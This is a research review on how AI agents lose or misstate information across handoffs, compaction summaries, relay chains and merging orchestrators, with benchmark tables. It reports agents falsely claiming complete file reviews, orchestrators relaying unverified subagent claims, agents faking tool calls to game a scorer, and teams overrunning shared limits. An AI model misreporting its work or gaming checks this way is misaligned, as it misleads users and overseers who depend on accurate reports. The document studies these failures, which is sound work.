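| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
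| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last row is calculated from the published counts. Delegation made incomplete runs much rarer, so fewer runs ended in a misleading report overall. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the final report almost never disclosed the gap.

The experiment assessed only the final report to the user, not what the subagents told the orchestrator. A subagent may have skipped files and claimed to have read them. Or it may have admitted the gap, and the orchestrator left that out of the final report. The orchestrator may also never have assigned the files to anyone. The first two are handoff failures, one in the subagent's report and the other in the orchestrator's, but the published results aren't enough to distinguish them.

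Subagents probably overclaim to orchestrators too, since the same models write both kinds of report. The rate could be lower, because a subagent with 40 files to read has less reason to skip any than an agent with 240. But each overclaim could matter more, because an orchestrator that receives only the final message has no log to check it against. Smyth and colleagues cite a system card in which Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In one infrastructure review, though, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had verified a subagent's main findings before including them.

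The evidence is better on what a receiver does with a false statement. In tests by Cerruti and colleagues, agents almost always acted on a false permission, and the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied didn't check one another's claims against the sources. Neither study measured how an orchestrator responds to "all files reviewed", but both make it likely that many orchestrators would accept it. Yang and colleagues leave for future work whether unfaithful claims spread to later agents and orchestrators.

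### Why agents write false reports

Agents may misstate their work because they lose track of what they have done. This would explain many of the misattributed numbers, since confusing a baseline with a new method is an ordinary bookkeeping mistake. The benchmark's judge also found far more mismatches between papers and the underlying work than overt cheating. It recorded failures on 52% of checks of whether the paper matched the code, but on only 1% of checks for hard-coded results.

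Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that longer runs had lower integrity scores, but the link disappeared once they accounted for the agent and the task. That doesn't fit a simple version of the forgetting explanation, which would predict more errors in longer jobs. Forgetting also doesn't easily explain how an agent could open one proof and claim to have read 240. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

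They also gave a model a single defective proof to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It had only one short file to read, so it is unlikely to have lost track of the contents. It may have recognised a familiar proof and reported on the version it expected.

Another explanation is that training rewards the appearance of finished work. If graders see only the final report, a model that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it. Training could also produce overclaiming even if graders made no such mistake. If the training tasks were so easy that models always finished them, training would not have taught the models to say when work was incomplete.

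According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI has attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs. This doesn't show whether the training helped, because there was no version of the same models without it for comparison. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training pressure causes overclaiming.

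Deliberate deception is the hardest explanation to establish. The benchmark's definition of overclaiming excludes intent, and a log can show that the information was in an agent's context but not that the agent used it when writing. That agents in SWE-chat conceded mistakes when challenged doesn't establish that they were honest, because Yang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent conceded.

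Some agents misreport knowingly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another study in which agents submitted the best of many near-identical training runs and barely disclosed it, although their logs showed they were aware of the practice. The evaluation group METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Those agents expected a scorer to inspect their logs and were trying to game it, so their behaviour is weak evidence about why an agent overstates an ordinary file review.

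An experiment could separate some of these explanations by giving agents an accurate list of unread files just before they write their reports. If the false claims mostly disappeared, the agents had probably lost track of what they had read, and software could supply such a list at every handoff. If the false claims continued, the cause would more likely be training or intent, and the list wouldn't be enough.

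## How losses build up over several handoffs

A handoff note that keeps each constraint with probability 0.95 sounds fairly safe. But suppose ten constraints have to pass through four hops. All ten reach the last agent only if nothing goes wrong on any of 40 occasions:

$$0.95^{10 \times 4} = 0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

The last agent therefore gets the complete set about 13% of the time. On average it gets about eight of the ten constraints, because each one survives all four hops with probability $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$. Most runs lose at least one constraint even though an average of 81% looks respectable, and one missing approval can be enough to cause harm. For the complete set to arrive 90% of the time, each hop would have to keep each constraint with probability 0.997.

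This arithmetic assumes that losses are independent, that every constraint is equally likely to be lost at every hop, and that a lost constraint never comes back. If only the first assumption changes, so that each note keeps either its whole list of constraints or none of it, the complete set arrives 81% of the time instead of 13%.

### Repeated summaries of the same rules

The ProgramBench runs described earlier allow a rough check, because Salle and colleagues looked for the same three rules in every compaction summary. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. At the first summary's rate of loss, about 2.9 would have been missing by the tenth. The rules that survived the first summary lasted much longer than the simple model predicts.

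Differences between models probably explain much of this. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 never omitted all three. Averaging the two gives a steep early loss followed by a slow one, even if each model loses rules at a constant rate. The models also compact at different speeds, so the mix of runs at the thirtieth summary differs from the mix at the first.

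The assumption that lost information is never recovered fits these runs better, because nobody restated a rule after a summary dropped it. Salle and colleagues report that Zahn and Chana, in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), found the same compounding when they tested facts.

Information can also be lost suddenly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes "context collapse", in which a model must rewrite its whole accumulated context at each step and at some point replaces a large text with a much shorter, less informative one. A steady rate of loss per handoff would not predict such a drop.

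### Telephone games

Psychologists have used transmission chains to study retelling since Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932. One person passes a story to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. Researchers on language evolution later developed iterated learning, in which each learner picks up a behaviour by watching someone who learned it the same way. As *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) explains, each learner sees only a limited set of examples. This transmission bottleneck changes the language from one generation to the next.

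Griffiths and Kalish (2007) modelled a chain of Bayesian learners, each of which learns from the previous one's output and combines what it sees with what it already expected. Over many generations, what the learners pass on drifts toward their shared expectations and away from the original evidence. If language models behave similarly, the text at the end of a long chain may reflect the models' expectations more than the first message.

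Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested this with 20 human-written texts and chains of 50 model calls. Each call had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. For properties such as length and toxicity, they fitted a line predicting the final value from the initial one:

$$y_{\text{final}} = I + s\,y_{\text{initial}}$$

If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly brings the value closer to the fixed point $I/(1-s)$, called an attractor. In the study, every combination of model, task and property had one. Texts were pulled toward it more strongly in tasks that gave the models more freedom.

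Results after one step poorly predicted results at the end of the chain. On one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but after nine generations Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. A developer who tests only a single handoff could therefore choose the wrong model for a long pipeline.

These properties describe style. To measure factual accuracy, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, translated English documents into another language and back 100 times, using models with seven to nine billion parameters. In one chain through Thai, a report that a lorry driver was fined after his load wrecked a car became a report that a small car received compensation after hitting a rock. With both main models, news texts lost factual accuracy roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French.

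Stricter translation prompts and a lower temperature, the setting that controls randomness, both reduced the damage. At a temperature near zero, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. These remedies may help less with handoff notes, because agents writing them usually compress information as well as rephrase it.

### Details that vanish at the first hop

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, came closer to a handoff by asking each agent to share the important parts of a message with the next agent. They used Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass a 195-word article about a library renovation through 100 hops, repeated this 100 times, and tracked 26 details. About nine details were left after 20 hops, and 8.8 after 100.

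Keeping nine of 26 details over 20 hops means that about 95% survived each hop, the same rate as in the simple model. If that rate had held, less than one detail would have remained after 100 hops, but the losses nearly stopped, partly because some details lasted much longer than others. The name of the city survived in every run. Dates and vote counts had half-lives of 7 to 57 hops, while hedges and attributed claims had a half-life of one hop.

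The shrinking text probably matters too. By the end, messages were down to about 50 words, so an agent asked to pass on the important parts had little left to cut. When the researchers asked a final agent to present the message to a human reader, it recovered almost none of the lost information because it had no other source.

In a pipeline with three or four handoffs, the early losses matter most. Applying one average loss rate to every handoff would overstate how many hedges survive and understate how many names and sums of money do. The exact rates depend on one article and on a prompt that invites agents to leave things out. None of the agents had a task that required any particular detail.

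The chains removed hedges, but they also softened overconfident wording. In a second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored the wording for assertiveness from 0 to 10. After 100 hops, all ten versions had converged on about 4.4, so a reader could infer almost nothing from the tone of the final message about how sure the first writer had been.

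### A relay with hidden rules

In these telephone games, the first message contains everything the chain should preserve. When agents hand over unfinished work, however, the sender may not yet know what matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, designed an experiment to measure how much of what agents work out for themselves is preserved through a chain of notes.

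The design follows a human experiment by Tessler and Madeano (2021), *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, in which people played unfamiliar video games and left written messages for the next player. The chains of players improved along much the same path as individuals who played alone with unlimited lives. The language models in Liu's chains did worse.

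Liu built 56 small text worlds whose rules and goals are hidden from the agent. The agent reads a screen, replies with one to five actions and sees the result. A life ends when the agent runs out of moves, triggers a rule that stops everything or reaches the goal. Each life earns 0 to 5 marks for progress.

One world shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show the correct dial settings. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match those settings and the agent has made one further move first. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops. The agent sees lamps change and lives end, and has to work out which of its actions caused this.

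Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, so copying a successful series of moves rarely works, while knowing a rule always helps. Each world comes with a designer's note that states the rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and 0.6% without it, so 300 characters are enough to state the rules in a form an agent can act on.

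Liu then compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row:

| Condition | What each new life starts with | What the writer of the note has read |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Memory | Everything the same agent has seen and said | No note |
| Record relay | A new agent with the full record of earlier lives | No note |
| Compaction relay | A new agent with a 300-character note | The previous note and the records of all lives so far |
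| Relay | A new agent with a 300-character note | The previous note and the record of one life |

All four conditions use the same versions of the world in the same order. Two further conditions, an agent with no information and an agent with the designer's note, set the ends of the scale. The table gives average marks, which for Relay and Memory cover lives 5 to 8. The last column shows how many lives a single agent needed to match the eighth life of a Relay chain.

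| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Designer's note | Equivalent lives |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 3.0 |

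Every model learned less in a chain of agents than it did alone. Eight generations in the chain learned as much as a single agent did in between two and a half and about four lifetimes. The notes passed between generations failed to convey between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history.

GPT-5.6-luna gained more from its history than GPT-6-luna did, but lost a larger share of that gain when it used notes to pass on what it had learned (48% compared with 30%).

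### Summaries of summaries

The four conditions allow Liu to divide the loss into parts, because neighbouring conditions differ in only one respect. With $R$, $C$, $F$ and $M$ as the scores for Relay, Compaction relay, Record relay and Memory:

$$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The first part of the loss comes from changing the agent. The second comes from compressing the full record into 300 characters once. The third comes from compressing repeatedly, when each writer has only the previous note and one new life.

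On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1-sol lost most, the scores were $R = 1.65$, $C = 3.47$, $F = 4.29$ and $M = 4.24$:

$$4.24 - 1.65 = (4.24 - 4.29) + (4.29 - 3.47) + (3.47 - 1.65)$$

$$2.59 = -0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82$$

Repeated compression accounts for 1.82 of the 2.59 marks lost, or 70%, and a single compression accounts for 0.82. Changing the agent caused no measurable loss, since a new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had played the earlier lives.

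The split looks different for the other two models Liu tested this way, each on its own ten worst worlds. The totals and some of the middle column come from subtraction.

| Model | Repeated compression | One compression | Change of agent | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 2.03 |

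GPT-5.6-terra lost slightly more marks from one compression than from repeated compression. Liu suggests that the weaker model is also worse at summarising a full record. For GPT-6 Astra, repeated compression makes up 82% of the total loss. That percentage is raised by a gain that makes the total smaller, because new Astra agents with the full record did better than the agent that had kept its whole history. Repeated compression accounts for 60% of the 1.80 marks that Astra lost to compression.

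It isn't clear why a new agent should do better. The record contains screens and actions but not the earlier agent's reasoning, so the new agent may avoid some bad guesses. The interval for this effect runs from −1.00 to −0.01, so the effect could also be close to zero.

Choosing each model's worst worlds probably exaggerates the role of repeated compression. With only three chains per world, some worlds were chosen partly because their Relay chains did badly by chance. The Compaction relay runs were new and not selected this way, so some of their advantage would have appeared even if access to the record made no difference.

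The result on all 56 worlds avoids this problem. Compaction relay raised GPT-6.1-sol's score there from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%. The interval for the recovered marks is 0.15 to 0.64. This result is less striking than the one from the worst worlds, but it better estimates the loss from repeated compression across the benchmark. On the 29 worlds where Liu ran the same comparison for GPT-6 Astra, access to the record recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost.

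Liu hasn't released the code, so the experiment is hard to repeat independently. The worlds are also small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses in real software work would be the same size.

### Why the notes level off

The rules of each world form a list of facts, so Liu could also check the notes against them. A second model read each note and answered a multiple-choice question about each fact, with "the note does not say" as one option. For GPT-6.1-sol, the share of facts that Relay notes gave correctly rose from 30% after the first life to 50% after the fifth, then stayed there.

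The rates of change from one note to the next nearly explain this plateau. A fact that was correct in one note was correct in the next 89% of the time. A fact that was absent appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If $x_g$ is the share of correct facts after life $g$, and every other fact is simply absent, then:

$$x_{g+1} = 0.89\,x_g + 0.14\,(1 - x_g)$$

The share stops changing when the facts lost balance the facts gained:

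$$x^* = \frac{0.14}{0.11 + 0.14} = 0.56$$

This calculation is not in Liu's paper. It predicts a level of 56%, and the observed level was about 50%. Starting from 30%, it gives 48% after the fifth life, which is close to the actual figure. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates of 87% and 15% predict a level of 54%, but the notes again reached about 50%.

The equation ignores facts that a note states wrongly. Including them would hardly change the level for GPT-6.1-sol, because they made up only 6% of the facts in late notes and writers corrected them at a similar rate (16%). The gap more likely arises because the facts still missing after several lives are the hard ones. If later writers supplied absent facts 11% of the time instead of 14%, the level would be 50%.

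The same calculation generalizes the simple model. If each hop loses a fact with probability $d$ and recovers a missing one with probability $r$, the probability that the fact is present settles at $r/(r+d)$. An agent in one of Liu's worlds can rediscover a rule by playing, so $r$ is above zero. For a rule like finance's approval in the billing migration, $r$ is zero unless someone supplies the rule again, so its chance of surviving falls toward zero with each hop.

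Liu attributes the remaining loss to the limits of what a single life can reveal. When a rule takes several lives to work out, an early writer has only scattered observations. The writer doesn't know which observations matter and leaves them out, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. When writers could read all the earlier records, late notes from GPT-6.1-sol gave 47% of facts correctly, compared with 24% for ordinary Relay notes on the same 12 worlds.

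In Liu's chains, often no sender ever had the missing rule, although the combined record contained enough evidence to find it. This is slightly different from losing an explicit constraint such as "wait for approval", which the sender had in plain words but omitted.

Scores kept rising until the last life, even after the share of correct facts had levelled off. Either the notes carried something useful that the fact questions didn't measure, or agents made better use of the same facts.

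### Stronger models and harder worlds

The loss was largest in worlds that a model could learn only slowly. GPT-6.1-sol lost 0.03 marks on average in the 13 worlds that its Memory agent solved within two lives. It lost 0.62 in the 20 worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or that it never solved.

The two strongest models lost the most marks in the "machine" worlds, where an agent has to infer what an indicator means from several configurations. GPT-6.1-sol lost 2.23 marks there and GPT-6 Astra lost 1.20. The four weaker models lost only 0.2 to 0.7 marks there, because they learned little even with their full history and so had little to hand over. They lost more in easier worlds that the two strongest models handled well.

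A better model therefore seems to move the problem to harder tasks instead of removing it. Developers also tend to give better models harder tasks, so a new model that does well on old handoff tests may still lose a lot of information in the work it is given.

### Longer notes and better instructions

Liu tried several changes to the instructions for the writer, using GPT-6.1-sol on its ten worst worlds:

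| What the writer had to do | Character limit | Score | Score with the plain request |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Revise the inherited note | 300 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| Keep a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 300 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Keep the same ledger | 600 | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark what was verified and record unexplained observations | 1,500 | 3.49 | 3.83 |

Only the request to revise the old note raised the score, and not by much. Better instructions can't supply a rule that the writer hasn't worked out. They did help in the translation chains, where stricter prompts preserved more facts, and in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, where asking for the speaker and uncertainty reduced false authority. In both cases the writer had the information in front of it and only needed to keep it.

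Ordinary Relay notes scored higher with more space, rising from 1.65 at 300 characters to 2.48 at 600 and 3.83 at 1,500, with no further gain at 3,000. Longer notes have room for raw observations that a later agent may be able to interpret.

These scores also suggest that repeatedly summarizing summaries does most harm when space is very tight. At 1,500 characters, an ordinary Relay note recovered 84% of the loss, more than the 70% recovered by giving writers access to the record at 300 characters. Giving writers both the record and 1,500 characters produced a score of 3.47, below the ordinary note's 3.83. The difference may be chance, but for this model, writing from the record showed no advantage once notes were longer. A typical summary of a coding session is far longer than 300 characters, though it also has far more to cover.

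### The same effect in agent memory

An independent study, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), supports the claim that repeated rewriting does damage. It examines agents that turn past work into written lessons for future problems and keep updating those lessons. Here the notes pass from an agent to its later self.

The researchers started with 19 ARC-AGI visual reasoning puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They gave the model correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons in one pass over all the solutions, but its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when it updated the lessons after each puzzle.

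The fall from 100% overstates the harm somewhat, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and it may have solved some of them by luck. A larger repetition with 33 puzzles and ten runs reduces this problem. Without memory, the model solved 58.5% of the puzzles on average, compared with 55.1% with lessons after one pass through the material and 38.5% after ten.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted how the model could update its lessons, while keeping the material and its order the same:

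| How the model updated its lessons | Accuracy |
| :- | -: |
| Could rewrite earlier entries | 43.2% |
| Added entries, could see earlier ones but not change them | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted entries, but could not edit them | 64.0% |
| Added entries without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

In the fourth row, no summary feeds into another. That change alone closes about 80% of the gap between ordinary updating and the raw records (26.8 of 33.4 points). Summarising once loses the remaining 6.6 points. The proportions resemble those for GPT-6.1-sol in Liu's worst worlds, although the tasks and measures are very different. One weakness of the comparison with ordinary updating is that a store that only grows also takes up more space than one the model keeps rewriting.

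More capable agents had the same trouble when they managed their own memory. Zhang and colleagues let four models freely inspect, revise and delete their lessons. All four improved at first and then declined. By step 400, three of them fell to or below their score with no memory. GPT-5.5, for example, started at 78%, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, peaked at 58% and ended at 48%, still above its 40% without memory.

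Cerruti and colleagues found the same contrast in their permission experiments, where updating a memory block by block led to many more unauthorised actions than writing it once from the full history. Rewriting earlier summaries has now done worse than going back to the original material in three experiments, on hidden rules, puzzles and permissions.

### Going back to the record

Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The next agent still receives a short note, so its context doesn't grow, but the writer has more to read. Over eight lives of equal length, Relay writers read eight life records in total, while Compaction relay writers read 36 (1 + 2 + … + 8). The gap widens with each further handoff, and a long enough record won't fit in the writer's context window.

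Storing the record may not help if the writer doesn't read it. Salle and colleagues tested a version of compaction that saved the full history to a file and included the file's location in the summary. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to roughly 0.24.

This doesn't contradict Liu, because the two methods use the record differently. In Compaction relay, every writer had the earlier lives in its context when it wrote the note. In the PaperBench runs, the agent had to decide to open the file, and it could recover most of its progress from other files anyway. An agent whose summary has dropped a rule also has no particular reason to search the old history for it.

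## What happens when several messages reach one agent

Each agent in a chain reads one note, but an orchestrator must combine notes from several subagents into one plan or answer. Suppose three subagents had shared the billing migration. One reports that every table has arrived, another that the new database is fast enough, and the third that finance hasn't approved the switch. If the orchestrator's plan covers only the first two reports, the approval requirement is lost, even though every note was accurate and the third subagent passed the requirement on.

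### Following a marked string through a network

Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, built 900 tasks for teams of two to six agents working in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps, the running of live software systems. Each task uses one of five network shapes:

- Chain: each agent passes its output to the next.
- Branching tree: one agent's output goes to several others, which work separately.
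- Converging network: several branches meet at one agent, which has to merge them.
- Fully connected: every agent can message every other agent directly.
- Custom graph: the connections contain loops and fit none of the other shapes.

In 232 of the tasks, the researchers gave the first agent a tracer, a unique string such as "DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5" that the team should pass on word for word. They then searched each agent's output for it. If an agent's layer is its distance from the start, the score is

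$$\text{durability} = \frac{\text{deepest layer whose output contains the tracer}}{\text{deepest layer in the network}}$$

In a chain of four agents, the layers run from 0 to 3, so a tracer that gets as far as the third agent, at layer 2, scores 2/3. The table gives average durability as a percentage.

| Model | Chain | Branching | Converging | Fully connected | Custom | All |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
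| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9 | 76.1 | 64.4 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 84.5 |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 75.9 | 77.4 | 49.4 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 49.3 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 62.6 |

Network shape accounts for 7% (Qwen) to 40% (Llama) of the variation in durability. Much of this variation is between networks with direct connections and networks where agents have to relay the tracer, so these figures don't measure the effect of merging. Mazumder and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores of the directly connected networks to the lack of relaying.

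Comparing converging networks with chains comes closer to isolating the effect of merging messages. Converging networks did worse than chains with all four models, although the difference for GPT 4.1 mini narrowly missed statistical significance ($p = 0.058$). However, the researchers wrote each task for a particular network shape, so the converging tasks may have been harder for reasons unrelated to merging.

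All four models are small or old by current standards, and larger ones may lose less. Mazumder and colleagues found that Qwen's durability in converging networks was four times Llama's, so the model matters a great deal, though they argue that a better model alone can't fix the problem at the merge.

### What the merging agent leaves out

The four models ran 180 converging tasks in total, and the tracer failed to reach the final layer in 90 of them. According to the logs, the merging agent dropped the tracer in 47 of those 90, although at least one incoming note contained it. In another 22, no incoming note contained it, nearly always because the first agent had never written it down. In the remaining 21, the merging agent passed the tracer on and a later agent dropped it.

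The paper opens with an example in which one agent specifies a verified container image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run) and another specifies a different image for the same deployment. A third agent writes a complete, valid deployment file that leaves out the verified image but would still pass every check of the outcome.

An agent can drop information even when the incoming notes don't conflict. In a logged run with GPT 4.1 mini, one of two incoming notes contained a "Critical Security Constraint" that all images must come from an approved private registry. The merging agent wrote a full deployment file, including resource limits and an update strategy, but left out the registry rule.

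Mazumder and colleagues attribute such losses to the merging agent discarding constraints carried by a minority of branches. That doesn't quite fit this run, where one of the two notes contained the rule. The merging agent may instead have dropped the rule because it had more material to condense. Putting the same constraint in one, two or all of the incoming notes would help separate these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't do this.

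A different part of the benchmark gives the minority explanation some support. The researchers planted a false statement with one agent and measured the share of later responses that treated it as true. With every model, this share was lowest in converging networks. For Llama it was 25.6%, compared with 55.9% in chains. The effect of network shape was statistically significant only for Llama, but the pattern suggests that merging filters out isolated claims whether they are true or false. An orchestrator told to keep everything might therefore preserve more mistakes along with more constraints.

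Searching for an exact string can overstate the losses. One tracer, "DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS", stood for a rule that included keeping raw data for 97 days. An agent could state that rule in ordinary words and still score zero. The researchers checked all 47 losses at the merge and found no word of the tracer in any of the outputs, which they take to rule out paraphrase. But a good paraphrase needn't contain any part of the tracer, so this check could miss it too. In the two losses they describe in detail, the rule itself was also missing.

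### Correct parts, wrong whole

Even a merging agent that keeps every word of its notes can fail, because the notes together may not contain enough information, or may not fit together. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, sets out when this happens. Let $y$ be everything the agents can see, let $\Omega(x)$ be what they would see if the true situation were $x$, and let $C(x)$ be the actions allowed in that situation. They can always choose an allowed action if and only if, for every possible $y$,

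$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

All the situations that look the same to the agents must have at least one allowed action in common. Otherwise, no reasoning or discussion among the agents can guarantee a right choice. In the billing migration, the receiver can't tell from its note whether finance has approved, but it may ask finance in either case, so always asking is safe, though slower.

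Agents that share a budget can overspend it even when each one checks its own plan correctly. For example, two agents may have a joint limit of 10 units and have spent nothing so far. Each checks its plan to spend 6 against the limit and goes ahead, so together they spend 12. Each check was arithmetically correct but left out the other agent's spending. A shared counter doesn't fully solve this, because both agents can read "0 spent" before either one pays. Either some component has to track the total and refuse the second payment, or the agents need separate quotas that add up to 10.

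Checking agents' information two at a time can also miss a contradiction. Suppose agent A must agree with B, B must agree with C, and A must differ from C. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but all three can't. Heng draws on a result from database theory that pairwise checks are enough when the overlaps between agents form a tree, as they do in a chain or when every agent deals only with a hub that holds the shared information. Pairwise checks may not be enough if the overlaps form a loop.

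### Giving the shared information an owner

Heng tested these ideas mainly with gpt-6-sol. In one task, a planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 command runs. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five attempts, using 57 to 72 runs. Showing the agents a live count reduced the median number of runs from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still went over. When the surrounding program kept the count and refused the 21st run, no team exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task didn't fall. Quotas of 14 runs for the executor and 6 for the verifier also worked.

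Missing information doesn't explain the four violations by teams with a live count very well, because an agent that can see that the team has used all 20 runs has enough information to stop. These violations are better evidence that agents don't reliably obey a limit they can see, and that software should enforce it.

In another experiment, which is closer to merging notes, agents matched terms between several vocabularies, such as two lists of terms about academic conferences. Even if each match looks reasonable, a chain of matches can equate "author" with "author of paper" when one vocabulary lists them separately. A single agent that saw all the candidate matches left no such conflict in 40 tasks. When separate agents each handled one pair of vocabularies and a program merged their results, conflicts remained in 9. A check of the whole network caught all nine cases, none of which had been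 caught by checking each pair of vocabularies.

The repair worked less well than the detection. The program notified every agent along a faulty chain, and each agent deleted its own match. The agents removed 47 matches to resolve nine conflicts, and the average accuracy score (F1) fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

A note can also become false before the receiver acts on it. Heng tested this in a simulated phone-support service by changing a fact after the assistant had read it. With ordinary policy checks, the assistant acted on the old fact in all 10 runs. A program that recorded what the assistant had read and rechecked it before each change prevented this every time. In 15 other runs, the experimenter secretly undid one of the assistant's changes. With ordinary checks, the assistant usually treated the job as done and scored 0.07 out of 1 on average. When the program watched for the reversal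 and notified the assistant, the assistant redid the change in every run and scored 1.00.

A last experiment hid the final event in a log, so three different answers fitted what the model saw. Longer reasoning, a second agent as verifier and majority voting all left gpt-6-sol near the one-in-three chance level. When given one sentence stating the missing fact, it answered correctly 40 times out of 40. In a follow-up with 80 tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 76 as if the hidden event had changed nothing, rather than guessing at random.

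These are small experiments by a single author at the company Tote AI, and several rely on failures the author deliberately created. They don't show that developers need Heng's general system. Where a conventional mechanism, such as a version check or a fixed quota, already tracked the relevant information, it prevented the targeted failures equally well.

### Facts that only one agent knows

The hidden-profile task, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, is a standard way for psychologists to study groups whose members know different things. The facts that everyone has favour a wrong choice, and the right one becomes clear only when members combine the facts that each holds alone. People do badly at this, and a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that groups spend much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones.

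Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the method into a benchmark called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose where people should go in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, East Town has shelter and volunteers, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

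- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together, the first two facts rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice because people can still reach it by the driveway. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

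Across 65 tasks and 15 models, agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1%. The tested models are now a year or more old. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. The set may therefore be especially hard for that model.

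Human groups tried three of the tasks. Discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had every fact. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between accuracy before discussion and accuracy with every fact for people, and about 31% for the agents (calculated from these figures).

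Larger groups of agents seemed to gain less from discussion, which improved accuracy by 34.8 percentage points with three agents and 0.6 with seven. But each group size was tested on different tasks, and every size except groups of four had only five to seven tasks. Groups of six also did better than groups of five.

### Sending, asking or weighing

A group can miss the right answer because nobody mentions a crucial fact, nobody asks for it, or the members hear it but give it too little weight. Li and colleagues tried to separate these causes by changing how the discussion worked on 18 tasks.

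| What happened in the discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised the disclosed facts each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents shared one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option, then voted | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| A program added all of each agent's facts to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

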